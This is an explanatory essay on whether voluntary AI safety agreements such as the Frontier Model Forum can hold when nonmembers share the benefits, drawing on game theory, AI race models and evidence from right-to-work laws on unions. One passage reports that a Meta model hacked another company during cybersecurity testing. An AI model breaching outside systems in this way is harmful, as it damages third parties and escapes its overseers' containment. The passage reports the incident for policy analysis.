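# Can voluntary AI safety agreements survive when nonmembers share the benefits?

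## What AI safety consortia do, and who pays for them

A voluntary AI safety consortium is a group of AI companies that accept shared safety practices or pay for joint safety work, though no law requires them to join. Members typically write common guidance on testing, fund outside research and warn one another about attacks on their models. AI companies that have not joined are called outsiders, or nonmembers. Nobody can make them pay, but they still receive much of what the members pay for.

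Imagine that two companies sell chatbots of about equal quality. One hires outside experts to check whether its newest model could help someone build a biological weapon, delays the release by two months when they find a problem, and shares what it learned with the rest of the industry. Its rival does none of this and ships on schedule. The careful company might recover some of the cost if customers and legislators could tell the two apart, but mostly they can't. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), most respondents had little to say about particular AI companies because they did not know enough to distinguish them. Anthropic belongs to the industry's best-known safety consortium and xAI does not, but in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 51% of American adults had heard of Anthropic's model, Claude, and 51% had heard of xAI's model, Grok.

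The puzzle is why any company would go on paying on those terms, and whether an agreement among such companies can last.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an AI safety consortium, on July 26, 2023. ("Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day.) Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) reports that the four companies called on others to join. Amazon and Meta joined on May 20, 2024. The news list in the Forum's *Publications* showed no other new members as of September 2026, so only two companies have joined in three years, although the invitation has remained open. No Chinese developer is a member.

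The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations, although its *Our mission* page rules out lobbying. Each voting member appoints one director, according to the Forum's tax return, as reproduced on Siviq, a website that carries nonprofit filings. The companies affected by the Forum's guidance therefore also run the Forum.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three requirements for applicants. The company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, so a developer some way behind the leaders can still qualify. The company must also have a safety record, which means publicly acknowledging that frontier models pose risks, publishing its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, supporting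 outside research, and having review processes that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". Finally, it must take part in the Forum's work and support it financially for at least three years.

Because the rule about delays uses the word "may," a company satisfies it by having a process that could stop a release. The criteria don't name any test result that would require the company to stop one.

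The sums are small. Members of the Frontier Model Forum paid $2 million in dues in its first fiscal year, which ended in June 2024, and its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts operating revenue for the following year at $3 million. The annual fee is probably $500,000 per company. The Forum does not publish it, but $2 million split among four founders and $3 million split among six members both come to that amount, and the first year's balance sheet shows exactly $500,000 still owed to the Forum. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, more than a million times that fee.

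In its first year the Forum spent about $1 million of the dues, mostly on getting started. About $400,000 went to pay, $200,000 to lawyers and $165,000 to advertising, and it made no grants. It hired its executive director in October 2023 and its first other employee the following March. By the end of July 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects from red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) to the point at which a model's biological knowledge requires extra safeguards.

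Research grants come from a separate fund, the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which the four founding companies and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023. A first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and a second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. Grantees have produced tests that safety teams can use. SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, whose 322 questions, with original micrographs and photographs, measure whether a model can troubleshoot practical laboratory work on viruses. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing whether a model would help with a bacterial weapon. The Forum reports only the fund's total, so it is unclear how much the AI companies paid.

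### What membership costs a company

The fee is the smallest part of what members contribute. Membership also takes senior staff time. The Forum's biosafety group alone has met every two months, and heads of policy and responsible-AI officers hold the board seats.

Outside testing is a greater burden, because the company has to give outsiders access to an unreleased product and may not like what they find. Some companies put it off. According to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026), OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for voluntary government review in June 2026, while the White House was still urging Meta to sign up. Meta had been a Forum member for two years by then, so the Forum's requirement to support third-party evaluation had not led it to join the review.

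Disclosure also carries risks. A company that publishes how it tests its models lets critics see what it did not test for, and a company that shares a discovered weakness has to trust everyone who hears about it. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee that companies need clearer guidance on what they can tell each other under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they volunteer to a government agency might become public.

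Delay could be by far the largest cost. A company that holds back its best model for two months loses two months of sales, and rivals use that time to catch up or move ahead. Unusually, this cost grows with the number and strength of nonmembers. If every serious competitor waited too, a delay would cost each of them comparatively little.

A company could take on any of these costs alone, and some do. A consortium adds the expectation that the other members are doing the same.

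### Which benefits reach outsiders anyway

A **public good** is a benefit that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person's use does not reduce for others. A stable climate is the standard example. A **member-only benefit** is one that a group can withhold from outsiders. Economists call it a club good if it can also serve many users at once, and Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give satellite networks and academic journals as examples in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A **free rider** is someone who enjoys a shared benefit without helping to pay for it. Blomquist and colleagues argue that free riding may lead markets to supply too little AI safety, because the company that takes precautions pays for them while everyone benefits.

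How far that is true depends on the benefit.

Members cannot exclude outsiders from the benefit of fewer accidents. When a member's precautions prevent a disaster, outsiders also avoid the disaster and the hearings and canceled contracts that would have followed. An accident at one company can likewise harm the others. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reports that the news added to concern about how developers in general contain their systems. Meta is a Forum member, so membership does not guarantee that a company will avoid accidents. Outsiders can also undo part of what members achieve. Meserole described adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission, copying its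 capabilities but not its safeguards. If that developer then releases the copy openly, the original company's precautions do little to prevent misuse.

*Public trust.* A consortium can partly exclude nonmembers from this benefit. Americans do seem to judge the industry as a block. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, nearly three in four said technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm from AI, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) ranks AI tenth in distrust among 198 categories of business, and seven of the ten leading AI brands lost trust over the year. But xAI, a nonmember, fell furthest, by 5.5 points, while Gemini, which belongs to Google, a member, gained six. This is weak evidence that the public rewards members and punishes outsiders, because the other members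 also paid dues and Gemini was the only brand with a notable gain.

Better information might help the public decide which companies to trust. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1 that scores models on how reliably they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, with the aim of helping users choose between them. The index gives buyers some reason to avoid a careless company. But it measures only how models respond to requests, so a company earns no points for delaying a launch or sharing a discovery, and a nonmember whose model responds well could outscore every member of the Forum.

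If members' good conduct reduces pressure for harsh regulation, nonmembers ordinarily benefit too, because a law on frontier models applies to whoever builds them. Hashim and colleagues reported in November that California had unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI labs. If the Forum's members persuaded legislators to wait by behaving well, xAI would also benefit, even though it is not a member. Only a law that treated members more leniently would reserve the benefit for them.

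Threat information is the clearest benefit that only members receive. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page describes a March 2025 agreement under which member firms tell one another about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models.

*Shared methods.* The Forum could restrict its methods to members but mostly shares them. Its briefs and reports are on its website, and SecureBio's virology questions are open to safety teams, regulators and academics regardless of membership. The newest example is a rating scale for "jailbreaks", techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Ferreira (2026) reported on the scale on November 10 in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. It combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easy the jailbreak is to use and how easy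 it is to discover. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invites comments from anyone until December 21.

Giving the methods away makes sense. A rating scale is more useful when more people use it, and if an outsider tests its models better because of a Forum report, everyone is a little safer. But the benefits the Forum could most easily sell to members often do more good when they are free.

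Suppose six companies each pay $500,000 into a $3 million testing program that saves every company in the industry $1 million in accidents and lost trust. Each member comes out $500,000 ahead, while a seventh company that pays nothing comes out $1 million ahead. If one member quits and the program and its benefits both shrink by a sixth, the quitter still gets about $833,000 in benefits without paying, so it gains about $333,000 by leaving. Every other member has the same incentive to leave. If they all do, the program ends, and all seven companies are worse off than when six of them were paying.

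### Three ways an agreement can fail

**Members leave.** This is the failure in the example and the easiest to see from outside. No member has left the Forum so far. A three-year commitment counted from the launch would have run out for the founders in July 2026. All four publicly backed the jailbreak scale that November, as did Amazon. Meta was the only member without a statement in the announcement, but that may mean nothing, since a missing quotation in a press release is weak evidence. Counted the same way, Meta's and Amazon's three years end in May 2027.

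**Members stay but do less.** A company can keep its seat while it shortens its tests or stops sharing anything useful. It keeps whatever trust and threat information membership brings, and its reduced effort is much harder to detect than a departure. *Wrapping up 2025*, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that practices fell short of emerging global standards despite the companies' public commitments, and that implementation was uneven in depth and quality. Because this finding covers AI companies generally, it doesn't show whether Forum members do more than they would have done outside, but it does show that companies can sign commitments without fully keeping them.

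**The standard is so low that meeting it takes no effort.** In this case every company joins and complies, so the agreement looks successful by the usual measures, but no company does anything it would not have done anyway. The test is whether the standard has ever changed a decision, for example by delaying a release, and people outside the company can rarely tell. The Forum's rule that reviews "may" delay a release allows for rigorous reviews, but also for reviews that never change anything.

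Fixing one of these failures can worsen another. A consortium can win back members by asking less of them, but tightening its rules gives its most reluctant members a reason to leave. A full membership list is therefore weak evidence that an agreement is working. An agreement survives meaningfully only if companies stay in it while it still places some burden on them.

### Why look at right-to-work laws

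AI consortia are only a few years old, so their record offers little to learn from, but American labor unions have faced a similar problem for generations. A union contract normally sets pay and conditions for all the workers in the group it covers, including those who never joined the union. In many workplaces, the contract also required every covered worker to pay something toward its cost. State right-to-work laws forbid contracts that make covered workers pay a union as a condition of employment.

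Such a law ends compulsory payment, but a worker who stops paying still gets the negotiated wage. An AI company is in a similar position from the start, because it has no duty to pay and gets much of the benefit anyway. Some states passed these laws, at different times, and others did not, so economists have been able to compare what happened to unions with and without compulsory payment.

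## When an agreement can hold although outsiders benefit

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argued that people or companies with a common interest won't necessarily act together to pursue it, even if they are all rational and agree on what they want. Social scientists had previously assumed they would. Olson's later encyclopedia article, *Collective Action* (2008), described farmers who would all profit from a tariff on imported crops. A farmer who doesn't contribute to the lobbying still gets the higher price if the tariff passes, and one farmer's dues almost certainly won't decide whether it does. So each farmer has good reason to keep the money.

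Olson concluded that members of large groups will not contribute to a shared goal unless someone forces them to or separately rewards those who do. By this reasoning, most labor unions could not survive without some form of compulsory membership, a claim that right-to-work laws tested. But Olson thought that small groups could sometimes cooperate without compulsion, and there are few frontier AI developers.

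### Why small groups and large members sometimes pay

Suppose an industry has six AI firms. (The amounts here are invented and can be read as millions of dollars a year.) A firm that joins the safety agreement spends 10 on safety work, which is worth 3 to every firm, including the one that paid. The industry therefore gains 18 for every 10 spent, but the firm that pays gets back only 3, so no firm would do the work alone.

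A larger firm might provide the shared good by itself. Olson's rule is that a firm will do so if its share of the group's gain exceeds the cost divided by that gain. Here the cost is 10/18 of the gain, or 56%, while each firm's share is a sixth, or 17%. Suppose instead that one firm has so much business at stake that it gets 12 of the 18, or 67%, and the other five get 1.2 each. The large firm pays the 10 and comes out 2 ahead, and the others each gain 1.2 without paying. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

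The large firm will still do less than the industry would like. Since it gets two-thirds of the benefit, it stops when spending another 10 would bring the group less than 15, even though the group would gain from any benefit above 10. It could threaten to do even less unless the others contribute, but Olson pointed out that doing so would hurt the large firm most, so the others have little reason to believe the threat. No AI developer obviously has more than half the industry's stake in avoiding accidents, so one firm probably won't fund a whole industry's safety work.

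Small groups can also bargain. In an industry with two firms, each notices what the other does and can adjust its own effort in response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that if two parties can coordinate, neither can free ride unless the other is in effect an altruist. In a group of a million, nobody notices one person's refusal, so members cannot bargain this way. Six firms are few enough to bargain, but each can still hope that the other five will reach a deal without it.

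### The test for a stable agreement

A **stable agreement** is one that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Claude d'Aspremont and three colleagues devised this test in 1983 for price cartels, where firms outside the cartel benefit from the high price without cutting their own output. Economists have since applied it to environmental treaties, which also benefit countries that don't join.

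With *k* members in the six-firm industry, a member gets 3*k* − 10 and an outsider gets 3*k*.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 2 | −4 | 6 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 8 | – |

A firm that joins moves from the outsider column to the member column one row down. If there are three members, for instance, an outsider gets 9. By joining, it would become one of four members who get 2 each, so it would lose 7. The loss is the same however many firms have already joined, because a firm that joins spends 10 and gets back 3. So nobody joins and every firm gets 0, although each of the six would get 8 if they all joined.

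Full membership fails the test for the same reason. A firm that quits while the other five keep paying gets 15 rather than 8.

All of this assumes that firms care only about their own returns. Each member's work brings the other five firms 15 in total, so a firm that valued its rivals' gains about half as much as its own would join without further inducement. Olson thought such altruism was too rare to matter where economic interests were at stake. Some AI companies profess a public mission, but an agreement that depended on such missions could fail if any member's priorities changed.

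### A clause that ends the agreement

Suppose the firms agree that if membership falls below four, the agreement ends and everyone stops paying. With four members, each member gets 2. If one leaves, the agreement ends and the firm that left gets 0, so it can't free ride. Each of the two outsiders gets 12 and would get only 5 by joining. An agreement of four firms is therefore stable, because no firm gains by leaving or joining.

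The lapse clause works only if the members who remain after a firm leaves would want to stop. With a minimum of four, they would, because three remaining members would lose 1 each by carrying on. A minimum of six would be better still if members were sure to follow the clause, since each firm would get 8 and lose it all by leaving. But if one firm left, the remaining five would get 5 each by carrying on and nothing by letting the agreement lapse, so they would want to ignore the clause. A firm considering leaving could predict this, so the threat would not be believable.

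Even this smaller agreement might never form. If nobody has signed, one firm's signature changes nothing, so having no agreement also passes the test. Every firm would also rather be one of the two outsiders, who gain 12 each, than one of the four members, who gain 2 each, so each has a reason to wait for the others to sign. If four do sign, the industry gains 32 in total, compared with 48 under full membership, and three-quarters of that 32 goes to the two outsiders.

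Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties under similar conditions, where no country can be forced to join and members may withdraw. In both of Barrett's models, one where countries decide whether to sign and one where they deal with each other indefinitely, treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. The six-firm example shows one way this can happen. If the industry had 60 firms and each member's work were still worth 3 to every firm, four members would still be enough to make membership worthwhile. The stable agreement would still have four members and would achieve only a fifteenth of the possible gain.

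### When outsiders also take business

So far the outsiders have benefited without harming the members, but members can also lose business by delaying a release. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Juvshik then warned in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* that companies that kept training could get ahead of those that paused.

Suppose each outsider takes 2 of business from every member. With four members, each gets 12 from the safety work, pays 10 and loses 4 to the two outsiders, which leaves it 2 worse off than with no agreement. With five members, each comes out 3 ahead, so at least five firms must now join. The lone outsider gets 25, with 15 from the safety work and 10 from the business it takes from members.

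If each outsider takes 5 from every member, five members get exactly 0, and only full membership leaves them better off than no agreement.

Lost business can make full membership stable. In this last case, if one member left, the remaining five would have no reason to continue, so the threat to end the agreement becomes believable. But a single holdout can now prevent any worthwhile agreement, compared with three in the original example.

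How much business outsiders can capture therefore matters a great deal for AI safety agreements. If customers would mostly wait for a Frontier Model Forum member's delayed model, the Forum could ask its members for real delays even without xAI and the Chinese developers, but it probably couldn't if customers would switch to an outsider's model.

### Covering the gap of 7

In the earlier case where outsiders take no business, but without the lapse clause, joining costs a firm 7 more than it brings in. An agreement can make up the difference with member-only benefits, penalties for members that leave or cheat, and charges on outsiders, such as the agency fee that unions collected from covered workers who had not joined. Together, these must be worth more than 7 to the firm deciding whether to join.

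Suppose a member would gain 7 by quitting, before counting what it would lose. It would lose security warnings worth 3, forfeit a deposit of 3, and pay the extra 2 that outsiders pay for insurance. These losses total 8, so it stays.

A firm that never joined has no deposit to lose. Joining still costs it 7 and now brings only 5 in warnings and cheaper insurance, so it stays out. Exit penalties can keep members from leaving without attracting new ones, and a large deposit might deter a firm that would otherwise have tried the agreement. To attract new members, the benefits and charges have to cover the gap on their own.

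If they do, each firm does better by joining, whatever the others decide, so all six join. The lapse clause could keep only four firms in, and only if each of them believed the agreement would end if it left.

### What repeated dealings add

AI companies face this choice repeatedly, because they release new models several times a year and each can respond to what the others did last time. Suppose all six firms join and agree that if any of them stops paying, everyone stops from the following year on. A firm that cheats gets 15 instead of 8 in the first year, a gain of 7, but gives up 8 every year after that. Cheating pays only if the firm values a dollar next year at less than 47 cents today. Most companies are more patient than that, so full membership could last without outside enforcement.

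Hidden cheating weakens this considerably. If the other firms take three years to notice, the cheating firm gains an extra 7 in each of those years before it loses anything. Cheating is then profitable for any firm that values next year's dollar at less than 78 cents. A company that expects the AI race to be over in a few years could easily fall below that threshold, since it has less reason to care what happens to the agreement afterward.

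The punishment has the same weakness as a lapse clause set too high. Five honest firms that stop all safety work to punish the sixth give up 5 each a year, so they would be tempted to forgive it and carry on. Barrett therefore considered only "renegotiation-proof" treaties, in which the other members would not prefer to call off the punishment. Members can avoid this problem by withholding something whose loss would hurt only the cheat. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a broker that would arrange deals between AI labs to share computing power and data, for a fee. A lab that tried to go around the broker would risk losing access to future deals. The strength of this threat depends on the value of those deals. The proposal assumes that they are worth far more than the fee and that labs would find it costly to arrange them directly.

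Two recent papers apply this reasoning to AI. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both indicated that they would favor a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines why that might not be enough. It models two firms that each decide when to stop development permanently. Continued development raises the risk of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits. If each firm learns quickly enough that its rival has stopped, both eventually stop under fairly general conditions. If they learn this very slowly, racing forever can be each firm's best response, and disaster is then certain.

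Faster detection does not always help, because it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting to see its rival stop first. If both firms wait, neither stops. The race also continues when each firm thinks it too likely that its rival would never stop under any circumstances, even if both would have been willing to end it.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let the two firms pause and resume development at will, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger grows as the leading firm's capabilities move further ahead of that research. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader has reason to pause until safety research catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what the firms expect of each other. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can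 build capabilities in private and reveal them only at release, because it can gain a larger lead before its rival responds. Members of an AI agreement would therefore need to know about each other's unreleased models, which companies have strong reasons to keep secret.

These firms hold back only because they fear a disaster would hurt their own profits. They would be more cautious if they also counted its other harms. The more serious limitation is that there are only two firms. An agreement between two leading companies would have to survive a third that did not hold back.

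### Pledges with sanctions

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) reached a more hopeful result in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. In their model, firms race in pairs toward a large prize. In each round, a firm either takes safety precautions, at a cost of 1, or skips them and moves 1.5 times as fast. The race lasts 100 rounds on average and the prize is worth 10,000, so winning matters far more than anything earned along the way. A firm that skips precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has won. Over time, firms copy the strategies that earn the most.

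Without an agreement, the firms' behavior depends on the chance of disaster. Below 33%, both do better by skipping precautions, because the extra speed is worth the risk. Above 78%, both take precautions on their own. In between, both would be better off if both took precautions, but competition pushes them to skip them. This is the range where an agreement could help.

Han and colleagues then let firms pledge to take precautions. The pledge takes effect only if both firms sign, and a firm whose rival refuses to sign goes ahead without precautions too. Nobody punishes a firm that openly refuses. But if a firm signs and then cheats, its partner can cut the cheater's speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5. In the most favorable case, the partner loses only 0.3 of its own speed by doing this. In another version, an outside institution imposes the penalty.

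When pledges are available, firms that sign, keep their word and punish cheats come to dominate the lower part of the middle range of risk, and firms that take precautions without signing dominate above that. When the risk is low, firms that openly refuse to pledge come to dominate, which is the better outcome in the model. A blanket penalty on carelessness would have slowed these firms for no benefit. But some cheats survive if punishing them slows the punisher as much as the cheat.

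The result depends heavily on how the pledge works. Firms that would pledge act carelessly toward any rival that refuses, so a firm can't free ride by refusing. The pledge therefore works like a lapse clause between each pair of firms. A real AI company can't be careful toward Google and careless toward xAI, because it releases the same AI system to everyone. In the model, each disaster also harms only the firm that caused it, so a careless outsider puts nobody else at risk. This leaves out the shared danger that makes outsiders a problem for an AI consortium.

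The sanction is also a strong assumption, because it requires that cheating be visible and that a company be able to slow a cheating rival to a third of its speed. Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts or damage to the cheat's reputation might work as sanctions. Contracts seem more promising for companies that have already signed an agreement, but neither would do much about a company that never promised anything.

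Real competitors may also behave less predictably than these firms, which don't react to being ahead or behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' choices varied with their position in the race and with what their opponent did. These patterns are only suggestive because they come from exploratory analyses of a short, simplified game, but they are a reason to expect trouble from members that fall behind.

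### Committing to go slower

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) focuses on a shared danger. In its model, firms compete to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed humans across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would hit everyone.

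Having more firms makes the race more dangerous. If the same total resources are split among more competitors, each devotes a larger share of its own to speed. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago that this happens because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

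In the same model, a single firm has a reason to hold back. If it can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This couldn't happen in the basic six-firm example, where one firm's decision had no effect on the others. If one firm's joining led three others to join, it would gain 9 from their work against its own net loss of 7, and so come out 2 ahead.

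These results depend on what the firms are assumed to choose. The finding about the number of firms comes from a model in which firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. In an earlier model by one of the three authors, Polborn (2025), competitors choose only how recklessly to pursue a prize. The danger again came from having at least two competitors, but adding more made them less reckless. Neither model alone is a good basis for concluding that an AI agreement gets easier or harder as companies enter the industry.

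The finding about commitment applies only if rivals believe the promise. They know that a company can announce a slower schedule and change it the next month, so they would need to see something that is hard to reverse. A membership rule under which a safety review "may" delay a release gives them very little reason to believe the company will slow down.

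## How right-to-work laws affected union membership

Right-to-work laws, which some states have had for more than 75 years, test Olson's claim that most unions need compulsory membership. Union membership falls after a state passes such a law, but unions don't collapse. In the 26 right-to-work states, 83% of workers with a union contract were union members, based on the state figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). Much of the decline seems to come from workplaces that lose their union contract or never get one, rather than from workers who keep the contract but stop paying dues.

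### What the laws change

An American union usually has to win the support of most workers in a bargaining unit, the group of jobs that one contract will cover, before it can represent them. It then bargains for everyone in the unit, including those who voted against it. In return for being their only representative, it has to treat nonmembers fairly. The Center for American Progress Action Fund's *Right to Work 101* explains that a union must represent every worker with the same diligence, whether or not the worker pays. For instance, it can't ignore a nonmember's complaint about an unfair firing just because that person pays no dues.

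The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 let unions and employers agree to a contract clause, known as a union security agreement, that requires workers to help pay for the union's work. A worker who doesn't want to join can pay a smaller agency fee instead. Such a worker can refuse to pay for anything beyond negotiating the contract, administering it and handling grievances, according to The Century Foundation's *Proposed National Right to Work Law Is All About Undermining Workers Power*.

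In 1947, section 14(b) of the Taft-Hartley Act let each state forbid these payment requirements by passing a right-to-work law. Twelve states passed one before 1950 and six more before 1960, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Right to Work Laws*. By 2023, 26 states had one, according to *Right-to-Work Laws and Union Membership in the Public and Private Sectors* (2023) by CEPR, a Washington think tank. A separate federal law covers airlines and railroads and allows payment requirements in every state, so a contract can make a pilot based in Texas pay the union despite the state's right-to-work law.

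Right-to-work laws decide only whether a contract can require the workers it covers to pay the union. Although people often assume otherwise, the laws don't ban unions, and workers in other states don't have to become full union members. The Washington Policy Center, which supports the laws, makes the first point, and the Economic Policy Institute, which opposes them, notes that forcing someone to join a union is already illegal.

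In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that compulsory agency fees violated government workers' freedom of speech. Since then, no public employee in any state has had to pay a union, so state right-to-work laws now matter mainly to private companies and their workers.

### Separating the law from public opinion

In 2025, union members made up 5.3% of employees in right-to-work states and 14.3% in the rest of the country. The laws probably explain only part of that gap. Voters who dislike unions are more likely to elect legislators who pass such a law and to vote against a union at work, so a state full of them would have few union members even without the law. According to *Right-to-Work Laws, Unionization, and Wage Setting* (Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd, 2022), the economist Henry Farber argued in 1984 that attitudes explained most of the gap.

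Comparing one state before and after its law doesn't solve the problem either. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Membership Historical Table for Michigan*, the share of employees who were union members fell from 26.0% in 1989 to 16.6% in 2012. Michigan's right-to-work law took effect in 2013, and by 2023 the share was 12.8%. The share fell by about 0.4 percentage points a year before the law and slightly more slowly after it. The decline might have slowed further without the law, so the slowdown doesn't show that the law helped unions.

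Economists therefore compare the change in union membership in a state that passed a law with the change over the same years in states that didn't. A long-standing dislike of unions doesn't distort this comparison, because it held membership down both before and after the law. The comparison could still be misleading if opinion of unions changed suddenly at about the time the law passed.

Murphy (2023), in *What Are the Consequences of Right-to-Work for Union Membership?*, argues that the way states came to adopt right-to-work laws since 2011 makes it possible to isolate their effect on union membership. The timing of these laws depended heavily on elections. After the 2010 elections, Republicans newly controlled the governorship and both legislative chambers in 12 states. Six of these already had right-to-work laws. Of the other six, Indiana, Michigan and Wisconsin passed one, while Maine,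 Ohio and Pennsylvania did not.

This is plausible, though voters who moved toward the Republicans in 2010 may have become less supportive of unions at the same time. Two checks by Fortin and colleagues make that explanation less likely. First, in the five years before the laws, **union coverage** (the share of workers whose pay and conditions are set by a union contract, whether or not they are members) showed no sign of diverging between the adopting states and other states. Second, when they compared the adopters only with other Rust Belt states, including Ohio and Pennsylvania, the estimated fall in coverage shrank only from 1.85 to 1.54 percentage points.

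### How much membership fell

The oldest laws are the hardest to study because detailed survey data for every state go back only to the late 1970s. David Ellwood and Glenn Fine (1987) instead used union election records to study how laws introduced between 1951 and 1977 affected new organizing, rather than total membership. The Pacific Media Workers Guild's *Right-To-Work Laws* reports that the number of organizing drives fell by 28% in the first five years after a state passed a law, and by another 12% in the next five. Successful drives fell by 46% and 30% over the same periods.

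The effect of this on total membership is less clear. The Guild, itself a union, gives Ellwood and Fine's estimate as a drop of 5% to 10%, while Fortin and colleagues give it as 5 to 10 percentage points. If 20% of a state's workers belong to unions, losing 5% to 10% of those members lowers the membership rate by only one or two points, rather than five to ten. The smaller drop is close to more recent estimates. Farber and several colleagues re-examined the evidence in 2021 with newer methods and found no significant effect.

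Oklahoma's 2001 right-to-work law gave researchers a better test. Using data from 1983 to 2007, Ozkan Eren and Serkan Ozbeklik (2016) compared Oklahoma with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it before the law. They used the gap that opened afterward to estimate that the law lowered private-sector **union density**, the share of workers who are union members, by 1.35 percentage points.

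Fortin and colleagues studied Indiana, Kentucky, Michigan, West Virginia and Wisconsin from 2007 to 2019. Union coverage was 1.7 percentage points lower in the year a right-to-work law took effect and 4.0 points lower five years later. The delay makes sense because a law may not apply until existing contracts expire, and forming or dissolving a union takes time.

But their results depend heavily on Wisconsin's public employees. Coverage fell by an average of 6.2 points in the public sector and only 0.8 in the private sector, and without Wisconsin's public sector the estimates were much smaller and often too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Wisconsin had imposed several other restrictions on public unions at the same time, so the researchers regard their main figures as an upper limit on the effect of right-to-work laws alone. They also found no decline in West Virginia or Kentucky,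 but those states adopted their laws late in the period, so the full effect may not have appeared.

Murphy analyzed surveys from 2000 to 2018 in the same five states and estimated that the laws significantly reduced a worker's chance of being unionized, even after accounting for other influences.

*Six facts about union density in the United States* (Bauer and Cole, 2026) brings together several of these estimates. It also includes a study by Bono-Lunn (2024) of free riding, membership and pay under these laws, and *Right-to-Work revisited* (Meszaros and Quistorff, 2025), which uses artificial comparison states like the one for Oklahoma.

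| Study | States and years | What it measured | Estimated change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eren and Ozbeklik | Oklahoma, 1983–2007 | Private-sector membership | −1.35 |
| Fortin and colleagues | Five adopting states, 2007–2019 | Coverage | −0.8 private, −6.2 public |
| Bono-Lunn | 28 states, with and without laws, 1990–2019 | Membership | −1.3 private, −4.8 public |
| Meszaros and Quistorff | Eight adopting states, 1970–2021 | Membership | −2 to −3 |
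| Murphy | Five adopting states, 2000–2018 | Chance of being unionized | Significant fall |

Bauer and Cole, who focus on the private sector, cite a smaller figure, 1.26 points, from Meszaros and Quistorff. They also list Fortin and colleagues' 0.8-point fall in coverage as a fall in membership. A worker who quits the union but stays under its contract still counts as covered, so coverage figures don't measure this kind of free riding.

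In the states that passed right-to-work laws this century, about 9% of private-sector workers had a union contract beforehand. The drop of about one percentage point therefore cut the share with a contract by more than a tenth.

Right-to-work laws explain a small part of the long decline of American unions. Private-sector membership fell from 16.5% in 1985 to 5.9% in 2025, according to CEPR's *States of the Unions*, and it fell in every state except Vermont. Bauer and Cole cite an estimate by Naoki Aizawa, Hanming Fang and Katsuhiro Komatsu, based on data from 1955 to 2019, that right-to-work laws explain 6.8% of the decline in union density, compared with 32.1% for technological change.

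### Lost contracts and free riders

The evidence is divided on whether the losses occur because covered workers stop paying. Bono-Lunn found that the laws substantially increased free riding and also lowered coverage. But other evidence, from the six states that adopted laws between 2001 and 2017, shows that private-sector coverage fell by more than 10% of its earlier level, all else equal, while the share of covered workers who were not union members barely changed.

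The two results agree that unions lost ground. They disagree about what happened in workplaces that still had a contract.

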